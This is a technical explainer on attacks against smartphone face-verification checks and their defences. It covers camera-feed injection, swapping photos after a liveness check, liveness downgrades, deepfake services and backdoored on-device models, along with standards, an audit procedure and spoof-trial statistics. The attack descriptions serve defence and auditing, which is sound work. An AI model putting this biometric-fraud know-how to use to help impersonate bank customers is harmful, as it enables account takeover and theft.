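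Liveness checks also differ in strength. A silent check examines the texture and depth of the face and requires no action from the user. A stronger kind requires fixed movements such as blinking, or shines coloured light from the screen and measures the reflection. The strongest kind in the study requires the user to follow random instructions, such as reading numbers aloud within a few seconds.

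Zhang and colleagues set out four properties that the whole process needs. A reliable environment means nobody has altered the operating system, the app's code or its models. Camera security means the pictures come directly from the lens. Reliable liveness means the check can tell a live person from a fake. Data consistency means that the pictures, settings and results stay the same from step to step, and that the server verifies this itself.

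### One person's liveness and another person's photo

In the study's clearest example of a data consistency failure, a fraudster stands in front of his own phone and passes the liveness check, which correctly identifies him as a live person. He then replaces the picture that the app is about to upload with a photo of the customer, and the server's model correctly matches her face to her account.

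The mistake is in how the server combines the answers. Let g be the model that computes a face embedding, e the customer's stored embedding and t the threshold. A server with this flaw accepts the person if

live(video) = true and similarity(g(photo), e) ≥ t

Nothing in this rule requires the photo to show the person in the video. A sounder rule takes the picture for the match out of the video that passed the liveness check:

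live(video) = true and similarity(g(frame from the same video), e) ≥ t

The table applies both rules to five invented cases, with a threshold of 0.80.

| What the phone sends | Live? | Photo's similarity to the customer | Video frame's similarity to the customer | Separate photo | Frame from the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's video and photo | Yes | 0.93 | 0.92 | accept | accept |
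| Fraudster's video and photo | Yes | 0.21 | 0.22 | reject | reject |
| Still photo of the customer, used for both | No | 0.91 | 0.91 | reject | reject |
| Fraudster's video, customer's photo | Yes | 0.91 | 0.22 | accept | reject |
| Convincing fake video of the customer, and a frame from it | Yes (wrongly) | 0.88 | 0.88 | accept | accept |

The fourth row shows why the liveness check and the match must use the same data. The server should compare several frames that it chooses itself, because a fraudster could otherwise insert a few frames of the customer into a video of himself. It also has to run the liveness check on the video it receives, since a "yes" from the phone might refer to a different video. The last row shows that binding the two checks together makes no difference if the fake video is good enough.

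### How the researchers found and tested the apps

The researchers started with 43,422 popular apps (12,503 from Google Play and 30,919 from Xiaomi's store). XFVSChecker discarded apps that didn't request both camera and internet access, then searched the code and privacy policies of the rest for words such as "face", "liveness" and "verify". It kept apps in which at least 70% of the names in some part of the code contained such words.

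This left 2,273 apps, and the researchers tried a random 100 by hand. They reached a working face check in 89. In six, they lacked something the check required, such as a particular bank card, but found people online who had used the check. The other five contained a face-verification kit but used face technology only for photo effects. The researchers then removed 60 apps for beautifying photos or making emojis, which left the 2,213 apps with server-side matching mentioned earlier.

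All but 78 of the apps came from Xiaomi's store, and they averaged 38 million downloads each. The search could have missed apps whose developers had scrambled the names in their code.

The team then tested more than 80 apps, at least three for each kit, using their own phones and test accounts. They ran each app in altered environments, such as a modified version of Android or a repackaged copy of the app, to see whether it would still complete a face check. Security experts examined the liveness checks and the data sent to the server largely by hand.

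No tested app could detect a carefully modified version of Android with altered camera and network functions. Defences also tended to have gaps. One bank's app blocked the tools that analysts use to observe a running program but didn't detect when the researchers edited the blocking code. A government app detected modified phones well, but its signature check was too weak to detect repackaging. Either app might have passed a test of only one kind of tampering.

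### Four kinds of attack on 12 software kits

The study groups the attacks into four classes and reports one well-known app for each of 12 kits.

| Attack (the study's name) | What the attacker changes | What should stop it | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness bypassing | The phone's liveness check, which he skips | A liveness check on the server | 1 of 12 |
| AB attack | The picture, after he has passed liveness detection himself | Matching a frame from the checked video | 8 of 12 |
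| Camera hijacking | The images, before the app receives them | A secure camera, or detection of the fake | 12 of 12 |
| Downgrade | The settings, so that the phone runs a weaker liveness check | A server that insists on the settings it chose | 4 of 12 |

A downgrade only helps in combination with another attack. The attacks usually required only the victim's account name or number and one photo, though camera hijacking may need several photos or a video. The attacker didn't have to touch the victim's phone, so having a better phone didn't make a customer safer. The researchers add that iPhone apps have the same problem, because server-side matching doesn't use the iPhone's depth camera and the attacker can use an Android phone.

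All 12 apps were vulnerable to camera hijacking, so the next table covers only the other three classes. The second column shows how many apps in the sample contained each kit.

| Kit | Apps with the kit | App tested | Liveness bypassing | AB attack | Downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 475 | Taobao | – | – | – |
| Webank (Tencent) | 452 | WeChat | – | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu | 332 | Baidu | – | Yes | – |
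| SenseTime | 307 | ZheLiBan | – | Yes | – |
| ZOLOZ (Alipay) | 277 | Alipay | – | Yes | Yes |
| CloudWalk | 241 | Antifraud | – | Yes | Yes |
| Megvii | 223 | China Unicom | – | Yes | Yes |
| PingAn | 191 | Pingan Jinguanjia | – | – | – |
| YITU | 50 | PuHuiDaoJia | – | Yes | – |
| FaceTec | 25 | ZenGo | – | – | – |
| Jumio | 23 | Jumio Showcase | – | – | – |
| Daon | 10 | USAA Mobile | Yes | Yes | – |

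WeChat's entry represents one attack that combined three classes. The study is inconsistent about two of the kits. Its text uses Pingan Jinguanjia as the example of the AB attack, which would bring the total to nine apps instead of eight. It also names Daon as a kit for which the researchers found no suitable app, but the results include one.

All of the more than 80 apps were open to at least one attack. This finding is less informative than it sounds because, according to the study, any of the 12 apps would in theory accept a false camera feed if the video were good enough. The more serious result is that eight apps were open to the AB attack, which careful design can prevent on any phone. Kits also spread the problem to the apps that use them. The eight affected kits account for 1,892 of the 2,689 uses of the 14 leading kits by apps in the sample, although some apps used several kits and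 developers may have added their own protection.

The harm depended on what the face check unlocked. Taobao customers who had turned on face login could log in from any device with no other proof of identity. On Alipay, a fraudster could have faked one face check to log in and another to change the payment password. WeChat also verified identities for some of the more than 3.8 million small apps that run inside it, so a flaw there could have affected other companies' customers too.

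### Three repairs at WeChat

WeChat's developers needed three attempts to close the gap, because each repair left something unprotected.

At first, the phone ran a strong liveness check with movements and coloured light, but the server's check was weak, so the AB attack worked. WeChat attached a checksum to each picture, but the function that calculated it was fixed and ran inside the app, so someone who controlled the phone could get a valid checksum for a different picture.

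In WeChat's first fix, the phone uploaded the video from the liveness check, and the server verified that it showed the same face as the pictures. The server didn't check whether the video was live, so a video the researchers made from one photo of the victim passed the face match.

The second repair added a strong liveness check on the server, using random colours reflected from the face. This stopped the fake video but made the service much more expensive to run, because so many people and apps used it. The phone also still had some influence over the settings, which let the researchers replace the random colours with a fixed series they could prepare for in advance.

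In the third repair, WeChat strengthened the server's check again, stopped the phone from reducing the randomness and began to look for unusual use. The researchers then found their attacks very hard to carry out, but they thought someone with altered camera hardware and a well-made video could still succeed in theory.

Zhang and colleagues found the first flaw in May 2021 and reported their findings to the affected companies, including those behind WeChat and Alipay. They also reported flaws in Chinese apps to the China National Vulnerability Database, which coordinated emergency repairs and issued 14 entries. The database recorded some repairs as late as September 2022. Alibaba, Baidu and FaceTec invited the researchers to test their software again.

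According to the study, companies had fixed all the flaws it mentions by the time it appeared in 2023. Outsiders can't easily confirm this because the database entries stay confidential for ten years. "Fixed" also means only that the reported attacks no longer worked, so the apps may still have accepted other false feeds. Most companies combined stricter checks, filters for unusual requests and a second proof of identity. They rarely adopted secure cameras or keys held in the phone's hardware, which would have required deeper design changes.

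### False camera feeds and deepfakes

Camera hijacking is an injection attack, which feeds false images into the software as if they came from the camera. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines such an attack as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts features from it. In a face check, the replacement happens before the model computes the embedding.

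An injection attack is a way to deliver content, which can be a deepfake or an ordinary recording. A fraudster can also deliver a deepfake by holding a screen that shows it up to the camera, which is a presentation attack. The delivery method matters to developers because a check for screens and paper may not detect an injected video, which involves neither.

When the 2023 study appeared, making a convincing video was the hard part of camera hijacking, but criminals can now buy help with it. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*, Group-IB found developers charging $10 to $50 to create deepfake images and other companies renting out face-swapping software for $1,000 to $10,000. Between January and August 2025, Group-IB also recorded 8,065 attempts, about 33 a day, to use injected deepfakes to get past one financial institution's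 liveness checks on loan applications. Group-IB sells fraud protection, and the figure counts attempts, not loans obtained.

Sellers also offer software that imitates a camera. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* reports that MIT Technology Review examined 22 public Telegram channels and groups where sellers advertised such software along with stolen biometric data. (KYC, short for "know your customer", is the identity check that financial companies carry out on new customers.) Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and their success rate is hard to estimate because a company may not know it was fooled. Okunytė's *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (August 2026) reports that Cybernews's own researchers found an Android toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear as live camera feeds.

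More recently, Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months studying how deepfakes and invented identities get past face and other biometric checks on Android. They tested eight banking and fintech apps and five biometric kits, and demonstrated at least one bypass of each. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) summarises their presentation of the work, released in early November 2026.

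This suggests that the problem persisted after the repairs of 2021 and 2022, but the result is hard to compare with the earlier study because Laskov doesn't name the apps or separate the simple bypasses from those that needed a good deepfake. An app that trusts a "yes" from the phone has a much worse flaw than one that accepts an excellent fake video, but both would count towards the 13.

### Challenges chosen by the server

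A server can make a prepared recording useless by asking for something unpredictable. Suppose it picks three movements in a row, each from a list of five. A recording made in advance has the right sequence with a probability of

(1/5)³ = 1/125

The challenge gives little protection unless the server limits the number of tries. If the fraudster sent the same recording 100 times, the probability that it would match at least one challenge is 1 − (124/125)^100, or about 55%. The server should therefore lock the check after a few failures and let each challenge expire within seconds. It should also verify the response against its own record of the challenge it issued. If it relies on the phone to report which movements were requested, a downgrade can raise the fraudster's chance from 1 in 125 to certainty.

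Random challenges are much less effective against real-time deepfakes. The fraudster turns his own head when the app asks, and the software puts the customer's face on the moving image. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* points out that requests to blink, turn the head or repeat a phrase show that somebody is responding, but not that the face in the video belongs to that person.

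Coloured light may be harder to imitate, because the software has to reproduce how each colour would fall on a different face, with very little delay. WeChat's last fix relied partly on this method. Better software could weaken it, so a challenge that worked in 2022 may no longer work.

### Signing what the camera captured

The kind of signature that protects a payment can also bind a video to one customer and one request. The phone computes

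signature = Sign(private key, hash(video) + challenge + account + purpose)

As with a payment, verification fails if someone replaces the video after the phone has signed it, and the challenge stops anyone from reusing an old video. Including the scan's purpose stops a fraudster from resetting a PIN with a scan that approved a small payment.

Signing the data in the phone's hardware is stronger than WeChat's original checksum, because a checksum without a secret key shows only that the data matches the number that comes with it. But the hardware signs whatever the app gives it, so if a false feed reaches the app before the signing step, the phone will produce a valid signature for a fake video. Attestation has a similar gap, because an unmodified app can receive false images from a modified phone or altered camera hardware.

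To close this gap, the phone has to protect the images all the way from the lens to the component that signs them. Zhang and colleagues recommend a secure camera for this but found that most phones didn't support one. App developers can't use the camera protection in built-in face unlock for their own checks.

Apps can make injection harder by getting images through a lower-level part of Android, which is more difficult to intercept, or by requesting frames from both the front and back cameras and checking that they are consistent. They can also record the screen and look for oddities, such as a picture whose resolution doesn't fit the display. However, anyone who fully controls the phone can eventually imitate these signals, and the lower-level camera functions may not work on old phones.

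### Making the liveness decision on the server

A server can prevent both the AB attack and the skipped liveness check by checking liveness itself and taking the face for the match from the same video. The fraudster then has to produce a video that passes and can't just send a false "yes", because the server doesn't rely on the app's liveness result.

The cost can be high, as WeChat found. A bank can limit it by using the full check only for account openings, PIN resets and moves to a new phone, and relying on the phone's built-in face unlock for everyday payments. The bank should delete the videos as soon as it no longer needs them.

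The server's model can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study by other researchers that found most servers with face verification didn't look for deepfakes. Those that do may perform worse with real customers than in published tests. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition*, a survey of attacks and defences, identifies problems with the data used in such tests, including demographic bias and laboratory conditions. A bank should measure the model's errors with its own customers' phones and lighting.

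The server should return only a yes or no, without the similarity score. *The Many-faced God* (Tan, Zhou and Li, 2021) showed that an attacker can use the scores to work out the victim's face embedding and then generate a face that passes. This succeeded 40% of the time after two queries and almost always after 20. The generated face also resembled the victim, so a displayed score can reveal something about what a customer looks like. Removing the score is one of the easiest fixes. An attacker can still learn a little from each yes or no, which is another reason to limit tries.

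### Detecting false feeds, and testing the detector

CEN distinguishes two kinds of defence. The first detects the method of injection, such as software that imitates a camera or code that intercepts the camera's images. The second detects signs of the fake itself, such as the traces that face-swapping software leaves in a video. They complement each other because an attacker has to both hide the injection and show a convincing face.

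Even a good detector can flag more honest applicants than fraudsters if attacks are rare. Suppose the invented bank receives 20,000 account applications each month, and 200 of them use injected video. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants would flag 180 fraudsters and 396 honest people. Refusing all 576 would turn away about two honest people for every fraudster, so the bank needs to give flagged applicants a second way to prove who they are, such as a visit to a branch. The detector would also miss 20 fraudsters, which is a reason to keep limits on new accounts low.

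Buyers have had few ways to compare such detectors. The established international standards for testing face checks against fakes, the ISO/IEC 30107 series, describe nine points where someone could attack a biometric system but cover only fakes shown to the camera. A product can therefore pass these tests even if it accepts any injected video.

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 fills part of this gap. It covers tests of whether a system detects injection attacks and whether it accepts honest users, so a vendor can't get a good result by refusing everyone. Testers also rate each attack by the effort it takes, including time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to the victim's biometric data. They consider the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of using it. This is useful when criminals sell toolkits, because a buyer may need only ten minutes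 to carry out an attack that took an expert three months to develop.

The specification excludes tests of fakes shown to the camera, so a product needs those tests separately. It also excludes secure elements and other cryptographic features, so a good result doesn't show whether the app signs its videos properly. An evaluation covers only one version of a product and the attacks that the laboratory tried.

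CEN approved the specification in October 2024 for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to turn it into a full European standard. The Swedish standards institute (SIS) adopted it in February 2026, according to its *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026).

An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is based on the European text. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that a joint group of security and biometrics experts is writing it because the subject belongs to both fields. According to the first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the standard will have more detailed requirements for security testing but will still exclude cryptographic features. If a vendor claims to comply with ISO/IEC 25456, the buyer should ask which version the laboratory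 used, since drafts can change a great deal.

### A second factor for large payments

Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on a face check alone for sensitive actions. They suggest asking for another proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message, when a customer changes a payment password. They also suggest allowing face checks only from a few phones the customer has used before, and watching for suspicious patterns, such as requests for one account from two distant places within minutes.

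A second factor helps most if the attack on the face check doesn't also defeat it. Suppose fraudsters use false camera feeds to try to approve 200 payments of $2,000 each month at the invented bank, and 5% succeed. The bank's customers lose $20,000. A text-message code that stops nine in ten of the successful attempts would reduce the loss to $2,000. Now suppose half of the successful attempts used videos of the victim taken by a trojan such as GoldPickaxe, which also intercepts text messages. The code would stop nine in ten of the other attempts but none of these, and the loss would be $11,000.

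For a large payment, a signature from a key on the customer's existing phone is therefore a better second factor than a text message. Malware on that phone might still mislead her about what she is approving, so the bank could confirm the largest payments through another channel, for example by calling her on a number it has on file.

Someone opening an account has no previously registered phone or key to use as a second factor. The bank can instead check the chip in the applicant's passport, if they have one, or accept the first deposit only from an account in the same name at another bank. It can also delay loans and large transfers for the first few weeks. If the face check has accepted an impostor, this gives the person being impersonated some time to discover the account, so the bank can close it before lending any money.

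## Checking the finished app: the advice to developers and auditors

After choosing defences for the model, the camera and the server, a developer still has to check whether they work in the app customers install. Li and colleagues' 2021 study of DeepPayload, the tool that hides a trigger in a finished model file, ends with two short lists of advice.

The advice to developers is to get ready-made models from trusted providers, encrypt the model file, check its signature when the app runs, and use secure hardware to store and run the model. For auditors and the makers of machine-learning software, the advice is to obfuscate models, scan them for strange structures, and build model verification into the software that runs them.

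| Advice | Threat | Evidence that it works | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the model's source | A file altered on its way to the developer | A valid signature or hash reveals any later change | The publisher's own training data may be poisoned |
| Encrypt the file | Copying and altering models in bulk | A memory-search tool recovered none of ten encrypted models; an earlier test succeeded in 18 of 29 apps | The app has to decrypt the model to use it |
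| Check the signature at run time | A replaced model | Checks against repackaging stopped DeepPayload in 34 of 116 apps | An attacker can remove the check on his own phone |
| Use secure hardware | Copying or altering the model in memory | Research prototypes run at usable speeds | Apps have no standard way to do this; wrong answers stay wrong |
| Obfuscate the model | Reading its structure and weights | One tool cut the share of weights an attacker could extract from 99% to 53% | The disguised model still works for whoever copies it |
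| Scan for strange structures | An added branch, as in DeepPayload | The branch is visible in a model viewer; the study didn't test a scanner | Some backdoors change only the weights |
| Build verification into the software | A replaced model | Only a proposal in the study | An attacker can alter that software on his own phone |

Signature checks are the best-supported defence against this attack, although the 34 apps resisted repackaging of the whole app and may not have checked the model file itself. Researchers have given the problem little attention since. Only three of the 44 defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues mapped deal with threats to a model's integrity.

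Both lists address altered models, the subject of the study. None of the seven measures would stop a printed photo or a fake camera feed, so a developer who followed all of them could still have an insecure face check.

### What a structure scan can find

An auditor can search a model's graph of operations for suspicious paths, such as the extra branch that DeepPayload adds. A scanner could look for a stored constant that can replace the model's answer, or for operations that turn a score into 0 or 1 just before the output.

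Neither pattern proves an attack, because ordinary models also contain parallel branches and constants. Li and colleagues expect harmful structures to stand out because popular models share many patterns, but they don't estimate how many harmless models a scanner would flag. A scan would also miss BARWM and TYPHON, the later attacks that leave a model's structure unchanged.

Other tools look for backdoors in a model's behaviour. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse calculates how much pictures would have to change for the model to give that answer. An answer that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. This makes sense for a model that recognises a thousand objects, but a liveness detector has only two answers, so there is almost nothing to compare. A face-recognition model that returns an embedding has no fixed list of answers to test.

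Obfuscation makes scanning harder. Li and colleagues suggest, among other measures, adding random, useless connections to the model, and a scanner may well flag these as suspicious. The auditor should scan the model before the developer obfuscates it, and ask for a record that links the scanned file to the one in the app.

A developer who trained the model can compare the hash of the file in the app with the hash recorded at release, which is simpler than a scan and reveals any change. Scanning is mainly useful for models from outside suppliers, because the developer has no trusted original to compare them with.

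### Newer guidance on models

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, turns several of these ideas into requirements that an auditor can test. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for safety-critical AI and high-value targets. A face check that approves payments needs at least level 2.

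The chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires signed models at level 1, and a check that rejects an altered model when it loads. (This is the April 2026 wording, which may differ from the final version.) At level 2, developers must also repeat their safety tests after compressing a model. Those tests should reveal a loss of accuracy, but they would miss a backdoor activated by compression unless they included its trigger.

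AISVS has no chapter on mobile apps, and some of its requirements suit servers better than phones. For example, Level 3 requires an emergency shutdown that disables a model's endpoint (the address other software uses to reach it), but a model on a customer's phone has no endpoint for the developer to disable.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on AI at the network edge, which took effect on 15 July 2026, covers smartphones. It recommends signing configuration files as well as models, because a changed setting can do harm even if the model is untouched. In one of its examples, an attacker raises the trigger of a safety alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. Lowering the match threshold of a face check would weaken it in a similar way.

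The Canadian guidance also suggests encrypting models separately for each device, so that a copied file won't work elsewhere. This would protect the file on a customer's phone, but a fraudster can install the app on his own phone and get a working copy there. Much of the other advice assumes that an organisation runs its devices and can isolate or wipe them. A bank can't do that to phones owned by its customers, one of whom may be the attacker.

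Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) is closer to the bank's situation because it concerns models on equipment the customer owns. Microsoft advises developers to verify the software environment by attestation and the model by its provenance (the record of where it came from) before releasing keys or weights. An app can follow the same order by fetching the key to a downloaded model only after the server has verified the app.

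### Standards for the face check

An auditor needs other standards to judge the face check itself. OWASP's older standard for mobile apps, the MASVS, covers the app around the model, including how it stores data, authenticates users and resists tampering. Its companion testing guide helps auditors check whether a biometric login unlocks a cryptographic key or only returns a success result.

The 2025 revision of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-63-4, allows a biometric login only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a key. It also requires a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Android's limit is five times as strict, but the physical authenticator rule improves security more. A server that logs customers in on a face match from any phone breaks that rule, however accurate its model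 is. The guidelines are written for US government services, but private companies may follow them by choice or because a contract requires it.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing face checks against fakes, describes how to run the tests and report the results but sets no pass mark, so a vendor that advertises compliance may have a good product or a poor one. The auditor should ask for the share of attacks that succeeded with each kind of fake, the share of real people the product refused, the number of trials and the product version tested. If a certificate includes a level, the auditor should ask the laboratory what it means, because the standard doesn't define any levels.

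The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, sets pass marks for biometric components. In its certification programme, accredited laboratories test how often a component accepts strangers, rejects its owner and accepts fakes. The certificate applies only to the component, so it doesn't show that an app uses it safely. A bank could buy a certified face matcher and still let its server accept a match result from a fraudster's altered app.

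### App stores and EU law

In its review guidelines, Apple tells developers who use facial recognition for account logins to rely on the phone's own authentication where possible, and to give users under 13 another method. According to Li and colleagues, some Android developers built their own face login for flexibility and compatibility, even though many phones already offered one. A developer who wants to build their own on an iPhone will probably have to justify it.

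Google and Apple also restrict the code that an app may download after review. A model is usually stored as data, so these rules may not cover a replacement model, even though it can change whom the app accepts.

These rules don't make clear whether reviewers look inside model files, and a developer shouldn't assume that they do. Li and colleagues' test with VirusTotal doesn't answer the question either, because antivirus scanning is different from a store's review. Even a reviewer who opened the file would need the developer's original to notice a subtle change. Developers therefore still need to test the model when a store has approved the app.

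In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for "products with digital elements", which include apps that companies supply commercially. Since 11 September 2026, the act as adopted in 2024 has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of a product, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list its software components and provide security updates. They will have to support it for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time.

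The act's definition of a vulnerability is broad and could well cover a model that accepts an easily made fake, but the act doesn't limit how often a face check may accept a photo. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list the act among the rules that matter for on-device AI and call for standards for evaluating the security of such systems. Until those exist, the developer has to decide what evidence is good enough and record the reasons.

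### An audit in seven steps

An auditor can combine this advice into one procedure, which requires the developer's written consent, test accounts, and the version of the app that customers will get.

**1. Inventory.** The auditor lists every model with its version, hash, supplier, location, threshold and image-preparation settings. The Canadian guidance adds a risk tier for each system (safety-critical, business-critical or operational). The app passes this check if the auditor searches its files, then uses every function, and finds no model missing from the developer's list.

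**2. Decision map.** The Canadian guidance suggests asking which decisions a device makes by itself, what inputs influence them, what happens if the device fails or someone compromises it, and what the fallback is. A design fails this check if the phone alone decides whether a live person is asking for a PIN reset. A fraudster may control the video the phone checks, a wrong yes opens the whole account, and there is no old PIN to fall back on. For every wrong answer that could cause serious harm, the map must show a check that the same attacker can't get past. It must also state the largest loss that could still occur, and someone in charge must have accepted that loss.

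In the third check, the auditor edits the model file on a test phone, changing something that doesn't affect the model's answers, such as a text description. This changes the file's hash, so an app that still loads the file as usual isn't checking it properly. The auditor also tries an old model with a valid signature. Separately, the developer builds a copy of the app with the changed model and signs it with a test key to see whether the server refuses the copy.

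The app passes if it rejects both files and falls back on something safe, such as the PIN, and if the server refuses the rebuilt copy. An app that detects the change but skips the face check fails. Passing shows that the checks exist and work, but an expert might still be able to remove the ones inside the app.

In spoof trials, testers show printed photos, screens and masks to every face check in the app, including the one customers use to reset a PIN. They also record how often each check refuses the real person. To pass, the app has to stay within limits that the auditor wrote down before the first trial, over enough trials to support the result.

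**5. False-feed trials.** A laboratory with written permission tries to feed false images into the app. If the test involves a supplier's servers, the supplier has to agree as well. The laboratory should try both combining one person's liveness check with another person's photo and sending a convincing fake video.

The auditor should fail an app whose server accepts a mismatched photo even once, because that is a design flaw. Any liveness check may eventually accept a good enough fake video, so the laboratory should report how much time, skill and equipment the easiest successful attack took. The app passes if that effort is large compared with what a thief could steal before another check stopped him.

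**6. Supplier records.** The supplier should state where the training data came from, who could add to it, which tests the model passed, and how many other apps contain the same version. These claims can be hard to verify. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out that claims about a large language model's training and release are rarely cryptographically tied to the files they describe.

Signatures can provide that link. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents model signing as the foundation for tamper-proof records of a model's history. NVIDIA already signs each version of the models it hosts in its public catalogue.

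Developers often invalidate a supplier's signature by changing the model. For example, compressing a model from 20 megabytes to 5 changes the file's hash, so the signature no longer matches. The developer then needs a signed record of the original hash, the conversion settings, the new hash and the tests of the new file. The app passes if the auditor can trace the file on a customer's phone back to the one the supplier signed.

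**7. Update and withdrawal plan.** At level 2, the AISVS chapter requires developers to release new models gradually and to be able to restore the complete earlier state, including settings. For a face check, this means restoring the old threshold along with the old model.

Restoring an old model can conflict with the rule that an app should refuse old versions. The developer can resolve this by re-releasing the old model with a new version number and a new signature.

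Withdrawing a dangerous model is harder, because copies remain on phones whose owners haven't updated the app. The server must be able to refuse results from those copies. Suppose a fifth of the invented bank's million monthly face checks still come from the old app. Refusing them would send 200,000 checks a month to the PIN or the helpline, so the bank has to plan for those customers. The app passes if the developer rehearses a withdrawal, the server refuses the old version within the promised time, and customers can still pay another way. The plan should also name the person who sends the 24-hour warning under EU law.

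### How many spoof trials are enough

Suppose testers try 30 fakes and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If each fake has a probability p of succeeding, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095. A face check that rejects all 30 fakes in a test could therefore still accept almost one fake in ten, which is above Android's 7% limit for simple fakes in its strongest class.

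To show a rate below 7%, the auditor solves the formula for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.07) = 41.3

This rounds up to 42 trials without a success. If some fakes succeed, the test needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Rate to rule out | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 trials | 22 trials | 30 trials |
| 7% | 42 trials | 66 trials | 88 trials |
| 1% | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |

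These numbers apply to each kind of fake separately. If testers divide 42 trials equally among photos, screens and masks, each kind gets only 14. If the app then rejects the mask in all 14 trials, the test rules out only acceptance rates above about 19% for masks.

A test with the minimum number of trials often fails good products. A face check that accepts 3.5% of fakes, half the limit, has a 78% chance of accepting at least one in 42 trials and so failing. An auditor who expects an occasional fake to be accepted should plan a larger test from the start, for example 88 trials with up to two accepted fakes allowed.

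The test would be too easy to pass if the vendor could add trials only after a bad result, or start again. A product that accepts exactly 7% of fakes has about a 5% chance of rejecting every fake in 42 trials. If the vendor repeats the whole test ten times, the chance of at least one such result rises to about 38%. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of every test of that version, including abandoned ones.

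### Why repeated trials on one face count for less

The formulas assume that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Repeated trials on one face aren't independent, because they all use the same photo, features and enrolled reference.

Suppose a printed photo always fools a face check for one customer in ten and never for the rest, so the attack's true success rate across customers is 10%. If the testers run all 42 trials on one randomly chosen customer, there is a 90% chance that every attack fails and they wrongly conclude that the rate is below 7%. If they test 42 different customers once each, the chance that every attack fails is only about 1%.

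Most real cases lie somewhere in between. A rough correction, borrowed from survey statistics, is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number per person, and r is the correlation between trials on the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). Android's minimum of ten people with ten attempts each gives 100 trials for each kind of fake. If r is 0.5, these are equivalent to about 18 independent trials, and no successes in 100 would give an upper bound of about 15%, instead of the 3% from the simple formula.

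Testing on only one phone creates the same problem. Each phone has a particular camera, screen brightness and software version, so 42 trials on one phone show little about a cheaper model whose blurrier pictures hide the texture of printed paper. This matters most for a face check built into an app, because the developer doesn't choose the customers' phones. Using only one well-made mask, one tester or one room can limit a result in the same way.

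For a sensible test of printed photos, testers might enrol at least 42 people of different ages and skin tones, print a photo of each, and spread the trials across the phones customers use, including cheap ones. They can try each photo several times, but should count one success for that person if any try works. If no photo succeeds, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the attack works on fewer than 7% of people like those tested, on that mix of phones. To make the same claim about one phone model, testers would need to test 42 people on that model.
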